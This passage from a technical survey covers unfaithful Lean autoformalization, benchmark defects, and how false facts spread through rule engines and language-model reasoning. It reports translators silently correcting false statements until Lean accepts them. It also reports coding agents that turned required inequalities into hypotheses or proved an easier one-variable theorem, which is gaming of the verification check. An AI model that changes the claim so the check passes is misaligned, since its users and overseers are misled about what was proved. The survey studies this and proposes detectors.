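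*AIProver* (2026) explains why a model can easily add or drop premises during translation. A formal statement has to state every condition and the type of every variable, but ordinary mathematical writing often leaves out details such as that a set is nonempty or that a ring is commutative. The model has to fill in these details, and it gets no signal when it guesses wrong.

### One theorem in several versions

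Take the textbook sentence "a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. A literal translation into Lean looks like this:

```
theorem max_a (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line means that K contains a point x where f is at least as large as anywhere else in K. The theorem is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no points at all. Whoever wrote the English sentence was not thinking of the empty set. The theorem becomes true with one more hypothesis:

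```
theorem max_b (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Further changes to `max_b` give theorems that Lean can also prove, although most of them no longer match the textbook.

| Change to `max_b` | What the theorem now means |
|---|---|
| Add the hypothesis that f is differentiable | Differentiable functions attain a maximum. Other continuous functions are not covered. |
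| Make K a set of natural numbers | Any function on a finite, nonempty set of natural numbers has a largest value. |
| Give K the type `Domain`, defined in another file as a nonempty compact set | The same as `max_b`, but the theorem no longer shows the condition "nonempty". |
| Add the hypothesis that K is the whole real line | Nothing, because the real line is not compact. |

The second row follows because, for natural numbers, the compactness hypothesis only requires the set to be finite, and the continuity hypothesis is always true. In the last row, the hypotheses contradict each other, so the theorem applies to no set and is called *vacuous*. Lean would equally accept a proof from the same hypotheses that f has no maximum.

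Adding a hypothesis makes a theorem cover fewer cases, so a proof of the new version may leave the original unproved. Dropping a hypothesis makes the theorem cover more cases, and the result is either false, like `max_a`, or a more general theorem that implies the original.

### Defects in published benchmarks

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, ICML 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems that developers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. Its checkers search each statement for risky patterns. Many of these arise because Lean's library gives every arithmetic operation an answer, even where ordinary mathematics has none. In Lean, 2/0 = 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers. When a checker finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor is not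 zero, and it reports the division only if that attempt fails. Other checkers look for values that refute a theorem, for contradictory hypotheses and for axioms.

The checkers produced 4,833 findings on about 10,000 problems, with a mechanical certificate of the defect for 398 of the findings (399 in one passage). Half of the certified defects, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. Most of the other findings are only warnings, and a language model dismissed 35% of those on ProverBench as false alarms. Neither the number of findings nor the number of certified defects measures the share of bad problems, because the audit counts different releases of the same benchmark separately, including seven of miniF2F.

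A small change in translation can make a true statement false. One FormalMATH problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M contains 2, 5, 10 and so on. N contains the same numbers and also 1, so M lies inside N. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b comes out as 0 instead of a negative number when b is 1, 2 or 3. N then loses 1 and 2 and lies inside M, which makes the formal statement false.

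Another FormalMATH problem concerns a sequence whose terms a_d sum to 2ⁿ over all divisors d of n, for every positive n. The Lean version leaves out "positive". Lean's library gives 0 an empty list of divisors, so for n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1. No sequence satisfies this, so the theorem is vacuous. Leaving out "positive" makes the hypothesis stricter and the theorem weaker, whereas dropping the whole hypothesis would make the theorem stronger.

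An omission can also be harmless. A ProofNet exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space asks for a subspace that meets the null space of T only at zero and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this condition essential, but the result holds for every vector space, because every subspace has a complement by the axiom of choice, which Lean provides. The Lean version is unfaithful in the strict sense, but a proof of it also proves the exercise.

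To measure how defects affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects that made them unprovable and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Other defects raise scores, since a statement that omits half of a problem is easier to prove. When the researchers tested provers on a corrected release of ProofNet, pass rates fell. The two effects can partly cancel each other out, so an overall score does not show how many defects a benchmark contains. These tests show that scores can move in either direction, but 20 hand-picked problems and two small provers are not enough to show how much scores move in general.

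Recent translations by models have similar faults. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reviewed 145 outputs from seven systems. All had compiled in Lean but failed the paper's evaluation. The review classified 132 as translation errors. Many were obvious, such as statements that are true by definition, the word `True` in place of a theorem, and hypotheses that make the theorem vacuous.

### Repair as a way of supplying premises

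Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, studied a tool that checks proofs written in ordinary language by students in a university linear algebra course. The tool translates each step into Lean, tries to prove it, and translates the Lean statement back into English so the student can see what it checked. Experts reviewed the translations from 23 sessions and found that the tool had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%).

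In 12 cases, the tool had repaired a student's error. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions do not match. Lean rejects such a product as meaningless before any proof begins. The tool then returns the error message to the model, which rewrites the statement until it compiles. The model corrected the mistake even though it was instructed to preserve what the student meant, including errors.

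When a model corrects a student's claim while translating it into formal language, it adds a premise. Suppose the student claims φ, and the model writes a corrected claim φ′, which Lean proves. The proof supports φ only with the premise "if φ′ then φ", which nobody stated and which is false whenever φ′ is true and φ is false. If the tool marks the student's step as verified, that mark depends on the unstated premise.

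The pressure to repair a claim is strongest when the claim is wrong. A prover can't prove a faithful translation of a false claim, and a faithful translation of a claim with mismatched dimensions won't compile. A system that keeps revising until Lean accepts its output can therefore succeed on such claims only by changing them, whereas it can leave a correct claim unchanged and still succeed. This fits the difference between 2% and 19%, although other mistranslations occurred because the model turned vague wording into a stronger claim than the student intended.

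Showing students the English version of each translation helped. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the mistranslated steps, and in 11 rounds of revision they found their own mistake because the tool's version differed from theirs. In three cases they missed the change, usually because the step had a green mark and they were looking at the steps with error messages instead.

*FaithformBench* tests for the same behaviour on a much larger scale. It uses 12,784 correct steps from mathematical solutions, along with a version of each that GPT-5.2 altered to make it false. Eight models translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of an altered step can be proved, the translating model has made a *silent correction*. If the translation of a correct step can be refuted, the translating model has introduced an error.

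The model Kimina declared x a real number when translating one original step, but a natural number when translating the altered version, in which a hypothesis implied 3ˣ = 5. No natural number satisfies this, so the theorem was vacuously true and therefore provable. All four models built for translation made many silent corrections. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, made the most on the three hardest of the four datasets. General-purpose models made fewer, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most faithful overall. The designers suggest that training translators to produce provable Lean also trains them to correct their input.

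A model has even more room to repair the text when it translates a whole proof. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed one number or symbol in a written proof and asked seven models to translate it. Five of them followed the change in only 6.3% of classifiable outputs and restored the original in the rest. The other two, which were designed to translate proofs, followed it in 41.8% and 26.1%. When an altered proof said to rewrite 4 as 5², one of these two still wrote 4 = 2². Gui and colleagues also deleted the reasoning behind a step while keeping its result. On miniF2F problems, the models filled the gap themselves in 57% to 86% of classifiable cases, which would keep a checker from detecting that the written proof was incomplete.

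Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on FaithformBench but was among the models that nearly always restored the original proof. Differences between the tasks might explain this. FaithformBench asked for a single statement without a proof, whereas Gui and colleagues asked for a complete proof that compiles and used well-known problems that the model may have seen in training.

Feedback from a prover can raise the number of accepted translations without raising the number of faithful ones. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) compared several methods that revise a draft repeatedly, including Self-Refine, which gets no feedback from the prover, and Reflexion, which does. A language model judged whether accepted outputs were faithful.

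| Dataset and method | Accepted by Lean | Accepted and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, Self-Refine | 82.1% | 77.1% |
| miniF2F, Reflexion | 95.9% | 75.0% |
| ProofNet, Self-Refine | 56.8% | 50.9% |
| ProofNet, Reflexion | 86.3% | 72.0% |

On ProofNet, most of the additional accepted outputs were faithful. On miniF2F, acceptance rose by almost 14 points while the share of faithful outputs fell slightly. On both benchmarks, the share of outputs that Lean accepted but the judge rated unfaithful more than doubled.

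Coding agents behave in a similar way over longer projects. Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, found that Claude Code, without explicit rules against it, turned inequalities that it should have proved into hypotheses of the theorem. In another project it changed real matrices to complex ones, because Lean's library defines a concept it needed over the complex numbers. Codex replaced a theorem about functions of several variables with the one-variable case, which it could prove. It stopped after the researchers reminded it of their rule that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem". (`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.)

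### Searching for counterexamples and contradictions

Some detectors examine only the formal statement. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) compares a numerical check, which looks for values that refute the theorem, with a vacuity check, which looks for contradictory hypotheses, and a semantic check, which looks for differences in meaning from the text. Adding up its results on three datasets gives these totals:

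| Check | Statements flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 173 | 4 |
| Semantic | 721 | 185 |
| Vacuity | 39 | 21 |

The numerical check is almost always right when it flags something, but it misses many errors. On ProofNet, the three checks together found 186 statements that the dataset labels as incorrect, and the numerical check found only 85 of them. It cannot find a change that leaves the theorem true, such as an added hypothesis that f is differentiable. It also tests whether a statement is true rather than whether it was translated correctly, and in one case it refuted a false bound that the translator had copied faithfully from the source.

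The vacuity check was wrong more often than right, but it found at least one defect that the other methods missed. *Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems* (2026) describes another check, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol spent 24 hours trying to derive a contradiction from the results that the proof takes from the literature. It found none. This is some evidence that the imported statements are consistent, but consistent statements can still be false.

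FaithformBench tests a translation by trying to prove or refute it, which works only if the tester already knows whether the original text was true. The benchmark's designers know because they altered the text themselves, but in practice this is usually unknown. Three models judged that 97.8% of the alterations did make the step false, so few of the silent corrections it reports can be mistakes caused by an alteration that left the step true. However, the test misses every change that keeps a true claim true or a false one false, so a translator that turned every true claim into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

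### Translating back into English

In *back-translation*, one model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the original text, and a judge compares the translation with the original. *AIProver* argues that this direction is easier because the formal statement already contains every detail.

The translator must not see the original. *claimcheck* (2026) applied the method to requirements written in four formal languages. When the translator saw the requirement, recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, averaged over cases where the judge should confirm a match and cases where it should dispute one. The loss was entirely in the cases it should dispute, where recall fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. A translator that has seen the requirement apparently tends to repeat its meaning even when the formal version differs. Comparing the two texts directly, without back-translation, lowered average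 recall by 2.8 to 6.0 points. For Dafny, a language for verified programs, one version of the full method had a recall of 92.3%, which still left about one case in 13 wrong.

The judge also needs criteria for which differences matter. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) has its judge check whether the back-translation implies the original and whether the original implies the back-translation. A translation gets the top score if both hold, and a middle score if only the first does, since it is then a stronger theorem. Otherwise it usually gets the lowest score. A translation that adds a hypothesis normally fails the first check. One that drops a hypothesis passes it, which is right for the exercise on linear maps but misleading for `max_a`, where the translation implies the textbook theorem but is false and therefore can't be proved.

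### Matching text and formal statement piece by piece

A judge can also compare the two versions condition by condition. Xu and colleagues have a model check each formal statement against its source sentence, which can reveal added or altered conditions. The model separately checks that every claim in the source appears in the formal version, which can reveal dropped conditions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried a related method on 92 problems, asking a model about one type of error at a time. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct.

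Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, require the judge to link each phrase of the text, with its surrounding context, to the matching Lean code. A link may have one empty end. The translation may have dropped a condition that appears only in the text, or added one that appears only in Lean. The judge then labels each link as faithful or unfaithful, because some unmatched material is harmless, such as a remark in the text that no theorem needs.

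Links to context are necessary because a statement often depends on something many pages earlier. For example, a linear algebra textbook explains early on that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, but a ProofNet translation of a later theorem covered only the complex case. The error remained after people checked the benchmark, and a later group of annotators corrected it.

GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, judged whole statements with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Repeating the test did not help much. On average, the models missed nearly two-thirds of the defects in all three attempts. A model's list of the conditions that changed in translation is therefore likely to be incomplete, even when the model correctly reports that something changed.

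### Comparing consequences

In the workshop paper *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) compare what follows from the text with what follows from its translation. A model reads the English theorem, writes test statements, and predicts which of them the theorem entails. Lean then has up to 30 seconds to derive each one from the formal theorem. A mismatch suggests that the translation changed the meaning. In a set of 2,183 pairs, the method caught 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language-model judge caught 63.3% of the altered statements, and checking that the statement compiles caught 41.2%.

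Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of equivalence is too weak to support their claim that this method certifies it. They count a translation as faithful if Lean can prove that it is true exactly when a correct reading of the text is true. Lean can prove this for any two theorems it can prove separately, so `max_b` would count as equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. The method probably works because of its thirty-second time limit, which is often long enough to derive a test statement from a theorem that nearly contains it, but rarely long enough to prove the statement without that theorem. A much stronger prover could make the test less informative. The method also misses what they call convention drift, where the text and the formal version use different conventions but every test statement gives the same result.

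### How error rates affect a detector's usefulness

The value of an alarm depends on how often translators make mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* gives a formula for the share of rejected translations that are really unfaithful:

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), about 70% of 3,752 model translations did not match the text. At that rate, a detector that misses 10% of unfaithful translations and wrongly rejects 10% of faithful ones would be right in 95% of its rejections. If a better translator is unfaithful only 5% of the time, the same detector is right in only 32% of its rejections. So as translators improve, people who review the rejections will spend more of their time on false alarms.

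False alarms can also introduce errors when a system responds to them automatically. If a correct translation fails a check, the system revises it, and a later version may be wrong and still pass. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on this effect for a fixed series of drafts. Adding a check can increase, by at most c × f, the share of problems whose final answer is wrong but passes every check, where c is the share of problems that previously ended with a correct translation and f is the fraction of those translations that the new check rejects. If c is 70% and f is 5%, the increase is at most 3.5 percentage points.

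In the Isabelle project, the author took a simple precaution that directly limits repair: he or she had the main theorem translated first and kept that translation fixed while the model worked on the proof. The model therefore could not change the theorem to make the proof easier.

### Should a translator add implicit conditions?

One objection is that a good translator ought to add some conditions. `max_b` is a better translation of the textbook sentence than `max_a`, though a less literal one. CombiBench had a similar problem with a competition question that asks for a proof that the midpoints between 997 points in a plane include at least 1,991 different points. Its first Lean version did not require the 997 points to be different, so they could all be in the same place, with a single midpoint, which made the statement false. The English question also omits this requirement, but every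 competitor would have assumed it.

A translation into formal language should capture what a competent reader would take the text to mean, not just its literal wording, and this often requires adding a condition the text does not state. But a model that is free to add conditions can also add one because it makes the proof easier, such as the condition that a function is differentiable. Lean treats both kinds of condition the same way, so somebody has to record which ones the translator added and why.

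The record should also show where each condition came from. The textbook's explanation that F means the real or complex numbers is a given premise that the translator can cite, even though it appears far from the theorem. "Nonempty" is a model-supplied premise if it is stated nowhere in the source, however obvious it seems. Feng and colleagues' benchmark puts quotations from the source in one list and unstated assumptions in another.

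Their results suggest that such a list makes checking much easier. They took 85 statements that are ambiguous without context, and wrote one context that makes the translation faithful and another that makes it unfaithful. When GPT-6 Astra had the context, it judged the faithful versions correctly 96.9% of the time and the unfaithful ones every time. When it had neither context, it recognized only 28.2% of the cases as undecidable and otherwise chose a reading without saying so. For 52 of the 85 statements, it judged both versions correctly with the context but gave a definite verdict every time the context was missing.

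So a model that can judge a written assumption well may still fail to notice that it has made one. Asking the model to list its assumptions is worthwhile, but the list will probably be incomplete. Settings in the formal language can catch a few of the missing assumptions. By default, Lean may declare a variable that the author never introduced, without warning, so a mistyped name can become a new variable in the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off so that Lean reports an error.

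For `max_b`, the list would have one entry: "K is nonempty; not in the text; added because the theorem is false for the empty set." A mathematician could approve that entry in seconds, and could just as quickly reject one like "f is differentiable; not in the text; added because the proof failed without it."

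## How a false fact spreads through inference rules

A rule engine uses a false premise everywhere its rules allow, whether a language model invented the premise or introduced it by mistranslation. The damage depends on the rules and on how many other facts the false one connects to.

### Applying rules until a fixed point

The way a rule engine builds a closure, round by round, can be stated exactly. Let F₀ be the starting facts, and let T(F) be the facts in F plus everything the rules yield from them in a single step. The engine computes

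F₁ = T(F₀), F₂ = T(F₁), F₃ = T(F₂), …

and stops when T(F) = F. Such an F is a *fixed point* of T, and the one that the engine reaches is the closure of F₀. The engine is certain to reach it if the rules never introduce new names. With 100 names, for example, a relation between two things can hold for at most 10,000 ordered pairs. Since the engine never removes a fact, it must eventually run out of facts to add.

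A rule is sound if its conclusion is true whenever its conditions are. If the rules are sound and F₀ contains only truths, then F₁ contains only truths, so F₂ does too, and so on up to the fixed point. This depends on F₀ containing only truths, which the rules cannot guarantee. In *Deep learning for noise-tolerant RDFS reasoning*, Makni and Hendler point out that reasoners treat their input as true, although data on the web is full of errors.

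A conclusion derived from a false fact can still be true. For example, an engine can derive that whales live in water from "whales are fish" and "fish live in water". Someone who checks only that conclusion won't notice the false fact. But if a conclusion is false and the rules are sound, at least one of the facts used to derive it must be false.

### One false link in a transitive relation

A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it links x to y and y to z, it also links x to z. "Ancestor of" is an example. Suppose a genealogy database correctly lists nine ancestors of Anna and nine descendants of Ben, and a model adds the false fact that Anna is an ancestor of Ben. If the engine has already derived everything that follows from the true facts, the new fact has these effects:

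| Round | New ancestor–descendant pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Anna and Ben | 1 |
| 1 | Anna's nine ancestors with Ben, and Anna with Ben's nine descendants | 18 |
| 2 | Anna's nine ancestors with Ben's nine descendants | 81 |

A third round adds nothing. The database now has 100 new pairs, of which the engine derived 99. In general, if m nodes reach the start of a false link and n nodes are reachable from its end, counting the endpoints, the link can add up to m × n pairs. It adds fewer if some pairs were already in the database, as they would be if one of Anna's grandmothers really were an ancestor of Ben through another child.

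The number of false pairs therefore depends heavily on where the false link is. If Anna has no recorded ancestors and Ben has no recorded descendants, the link produces only one false pair. If Anna and her ancestors number 500, and Ben and his descendants number 500, it can produce 250,000. Most of those pairs include neither Anna nor Ben, so a reader who notices that one is wrong can't tell from it which link caused the error.

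### Identity links and type rules

An identity link marks two names as referring to the same thing, so an engine copies every fact about one name to the other. Suppose a model links Paris in France to Paris in Texas, and the database has 500 facts about the French city and 200 different facts about the Texan one. The engine adds 700 facts, including that Paris in Texas is the capital of France. Identity is also transitive, so if each city already has ten names from different databases, the false link creates 100 pairs of names that supposedly refer to the same place.

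Type rules infer what kind of thing something is from the relations it appears in. Paulheim and Bizer (2013), in *Type Inference on Noisy RDF Data*, applied three such rules to the entry for Germany in DBpedia, a knowledge graph that a program extracts from Wikipedia:

- If x belongs to a class, x also belongs to every larger class that contains it.
- If x has relation R to something, x has the type that the database's designers specified for the subjects of R.
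- If something has relation R to y, y has the type that they specified for the objects of R.

The rules gave Germany 23 types, only three of them correct. The others included mountain, person, stadium, record label and sports team. "Mountain" came from a single triple, which named Germany as the source mountain of the river Mže. DBpedia had more than 38,000 statements about Germany, and at most 20 false ones were enough to produce the 20 wrong types.

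Paulheim and Bizer conclude that this kind of reasoning gives meaningless results even if 99.9% of a knowledge base is correct. That is convincing for heavily connected entries such as Germany, where the damage is concentrated. An error rate of 0.1% would mean about 38 false statements about Germany. The average DBpedia entry had only about 17 incoming and outgoing properties. If each corresponds to one statement and errors are independent, such an entry has a 1.7% chance of containing any error at that rate.

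Some wrong types don't clearly come from a false fact. Germany became a "military conflict" because a triple listed it as a battle of a British army corps. Whoever entered this probably meant that the corps fought in Germany, which is true. The error arises because the rule relies on a narrower meaning of the relation, much as a mistranslated condition changes a theorem.

Paulheim and Bizer replaced the rules with a weighted vote. Each link counts toward the types that usually appear with that relation, so one bad link among 38,000 has almost no effect. With a suitable cut-off, 95% to 99% of the types the method assigned were correct. However, a vote doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct, and a correct type can lose if only one link supports it.

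### Why one contradiction can prove everything

An engine that uses only Horn rules can list Germany as both a country and a person without any trouble, because nothing in its rules forbids it. Adding the statement "no country is a person" turns the hidden error into a contradiction. This is useful as an alarm, but contradictory premises, as noted earlier, entail everything in classical logic. To see why, let P be "Germany is a person" and Q any statement at all, such as "the moon is made of cheese":

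1. P, from the false type.
2. Not P, because Germany is a country and no country is a person.
3. P or Q, from step 1, because an "or" statement is true if either half is.
4. Q, from steps 2 and 3, because ruling out P leaves only Q.

In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, which logicians call *explosion*. Provers such as Prover9 prove Q by adding "not Q" to the premises and searching for a contradiction. If the premises already contradict one another, the prover may find that contradiction and report Q as proved, even though the contradiction doesn't depend on "not Q". Other reasoners check for consistency first and stop without answering if the check fails, so a single false fact can make the whole database unusable. *Logical Neural Networks* (2020) notes that incorrect axioms typically make an ontology (a formal description of a domain's classes and relations)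 inconsistent and hamper inference.

Paraconsistent logics, such as the one Allen and colleagues use to handle a model's contradictory answers, block explosion by rejecting one of these steps. In a common version, a statement can be both true and false. Suppose P is both and Q is only false. Then "not P" and "P or Q" are both true (as well as false). Step 4 leads from these true statements to Q, which is not true, so the logic rejects the step. But it also rejects the same step in harmless cases. From "the patient takes aspirin or ibuprofen" and "the patient does not take aspirin", we can no longer conclude that the patient takes ibuprofen unless we also assume that the statement about aspirin is not contradictory.

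Another approach keeps classical logic but applies it only to consistent parts of the database. The system finds the largest sets of facts that are consistent with the rules, and accepts a conclusion only if it follows from each one. Here there are two such sets, one without "Germany is a country" and one without "Germany is a person". Both contain "Berlin is the capital of Germany", so the system accepts it.

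Both methods limit the damage from a contradiction, but they don't identify which statement is false. They also have no effect on errors that don't contradict anything. If the database has no birth dates or other facts that conflict with Anna being Ben's ancestor, all 100 false pairs stay.

### How much rule engines multiply facts

Automatically built knowledge graphs can contain many false facts. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that roughly 600,000 triples in one such graph, NELL, are wrong, about 26% of the total. If the errors were independent, all three inputs to a rule with three conditions would be true about 41% of the time.

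The most direct way to measure how far a false fact spreads would be to insert false triples into a clean knowledge graph, run a rule engine, and count the false conclusions. Loesch, Singh and colleagues come close to this in *NSORN*. They insert several kinds of false facts into small ontologies and distinguish errors that change what a reasoner would derive from errors that do not, such as a false statement that matches no rule's conditions. But they measure how highly neural networks rank the correct inferences, not how many false ones a rule engine would add.

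Their data still give an idea of how far errors could spread, because they ran a conventional logical reasoner on the clean ontologies to find everything that follows from them. Adding up their training, test and validation sets gives the approximate number of relations between individuals after reasoning.

| Ontology | Stated relations | Relations after reasoning | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (kinship) | 1,337 | 192,000 | 144-fold |
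| Pizza (100 individuals) | 922 | 28,900 | 31-fold |
| OWL2Bench (universities) | 488 | 1,600 | 3-fold |

These averages show that the same kind of mistake can have very different consequences in different databases, although they are for true facts and do not mean that a false kinship fact would cause 144 errors. A likely reason for the difference is that facts about relatives form longer chains, which give transitive rules more to combine. The number of rules doesn't explain it, since OWL2Bench has more transitive relations than the family ontology and more rules of several other kinds.

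### Errors in chains of model text

A language model that reasons in ordinary text does not apply fixed rules, so it can introduce an error even when all its inputs are true. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, had people check answers from three systems that retrieve triples and pass them to a model. On average, 29.65% of the responses contained a statement that conflicted with the triples or with the facts. In one case, a model asked to name a business conference with a particular sponsor chose an event that sounded like one, although the triples identified a different event as the conference.

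A model can also reach a right answer after stating something false. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 reasoning traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash for each of about 2,000 factual questions and used a model with web search to check every fact in the traces.

| Dataset | Right answers when all facts were correct | Right answers with at least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
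| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could explain these gaps by causing both more false facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces with false facts to clean traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind and dropped those where the traces were all right or all wrong. They plotted the success rate of traces with false facts against that of clean traces. A line through the origin with slope 1 would mean no difference. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which they interpret as a remaining effect of false facts.

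The slopes are weaker evidence than they appear, because a rate based on as few as ten traces is partly due to chance. Questions with unusually high or low rates among clean traces will tend to have less extreme rates among the others. This alone would push the slope below 1. The average difference within questions would be a better measure.

In a simulation by Gekhman and colleagues, choosing only traces with correct facts, instead of any traces that state facts, raised accuracy from 30.2% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 58.4% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This suggests that the correctness of the facts makes only a small difference, but the gain would also be small if many questions had no such traces to choose from. None of these comparisons inserted a false fact, so they cannot rule out that whatever caused the false fact also caused the wrong answer.

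Unlike a rule engine, a language model can drop an error it receives. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer the same prompt in turn, each with access to the earlier answers, and tracked individual claims from one answer to the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Preserved as an error | 21.3% |
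| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 7.3% |
| Overcorrected (a true claim became worse) | 3.8% |
| Transformed into something else | 1.6% |

Over three models, the average hallucination score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 to 0.272. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later models removed or distorted true claims along with false ones.

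Part of the improvement probably comes from the order of the models. The reported averages match exactly if GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. In a separate test with different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, and chains that ended with Llama finished at 0.263 and 0.271. GPT-5.3 did better as the last writer than as the first, which supports the claim that errors fade. But perhaps only half of the reported drop comes from errors fading, and the rest from ending with a model that scores lower on this measure.

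### When derived facts return as evidence

Errors can also spread from one system to another. In the drug example from the first section, a model supplied the premise m1, that drug B blocks enzyme E, and the engine derived that the patient has a raised level of drug A. Suppose the program saves this conclusion in the patient's record without its source, and the next program reads it as a given premise. If somebody then asks a model whether B blocks E, the model may retrieve the record and cite the raised level as evidence that it does. Patient data now appears to support the premise, even though the raised level was derived from that premise.

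This kind of copying makes agreement misleading. Suppose two sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely in advance. If the sources are independent and agree, the probability that they are right is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

If one copied the other, their agreement adds no evidence and the probability is still 80%. A database that stores both answers without their history cannot distinguish the two cases. Withdrawing the original premise may also leave the saved copy in place, which a later section covers.

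A model can also learn a false fact from its own output during training. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model for a correct final answer regardless of its reasoning. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and then names Everest as the highest mountain, the reward reinforces the whole text, including the false statement.

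Researchers trained six open models on two sets of factual questions and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They made each false statement one of four options in a multiple-choice question, and tested the models before and after the training step that rewarded it. On average, the models chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often after that step. For unrewarded false statements, which came from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points.

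The models retained false statements they had corrected in the same text about as well as those they had not, with a difference of at most 0.18 points for any model. The effect was strongest for hard questions, probably because the training method gives each correct answer more weight when correct answers are rare. It also persisted through a second round of training.

Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a statement from a list differs from producing it in free text, but they also found that the probability of generating the rewarded statements rose sharply. In another version of the test, where "none of the above" was the correct choice, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward.

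Training on a false fact can damage true facts that have no logical connection to it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, trained four models on altered facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They then tested facts the models had known before the training, up to five links away from the altered ones in a graph of Wikipedia facts. About 36% of the tested answers became wrong, with more errors among facts about highly connected entities. The training used 150 question-and-answer pairs for each altered fact, so a single false sentence in a training set would presumably do much less damage. A rule engine cannot cause this kind of damage, because it never deletes a fact.

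OpenIKLR already faces the problem that a premise's writer and checker can share a false belief, and memorized errors could make this worse. Taking the majority of five answers from the same model would not help much, since all five could repeat the same memorized error.

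## Recording which facts came from a model

If a program saves a derived drug level without its source, the next program can wrongly treat it as patient data. *Provenance*, a record of where each fact came from and which other facts went into it, prevents this. It also lets a doctor see which of the statements behind an alert came from a language model, though it does not correct false ones.

### What a useful record holds

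The record for each premise has to lead back to its source. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026), a proposed design for systems that retrieve facts for a language model, lists six fields: the source, the location within it, a hash of the passage, the extracted text, the time, and the validator that accepted the fact. The hash is a short code computed from the passage, and it no longer matches if somebody later edits the passage.

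A model-supplied premise has no source passage, so its record has to describe the event that produced it. An entry for m1 in the drug example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Drug B blocks enzyme E |
| Status | Model-supplied |
| Asserted by | Name and exact version of the model |
| Prompt | Full text and settings |
| Evidence shown | Two passages from a drug leaflet, with their hashes |
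| Output | The model's reply, word for word |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:20 |
| Reason for the call | The solver returned "unknown" |
| Checked by | Nobody yet |

The prompt affects how strong the statement is as evidence. "B blocks E" is weaker evidence when the prompt asks for premises that prove a given conclusion, as OpenIKLR's does, than when it asks a neutral question about what B does.

The record should include the model's reply, because running the same prompt again may not reproduce it. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) ran 500 questions 50 times each with settings that should make a model deterministic. The wording still varied about 1% to 7% of the time.

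A fact's status can be given, derived or model-supplied. The record for a derived fact must also show which premises it depends on, because the status alone doesn't show whether any of them came from a model. The alert would have the same status if the engine had derived it entirely from a drug database.

### How knowledge graphs store the record

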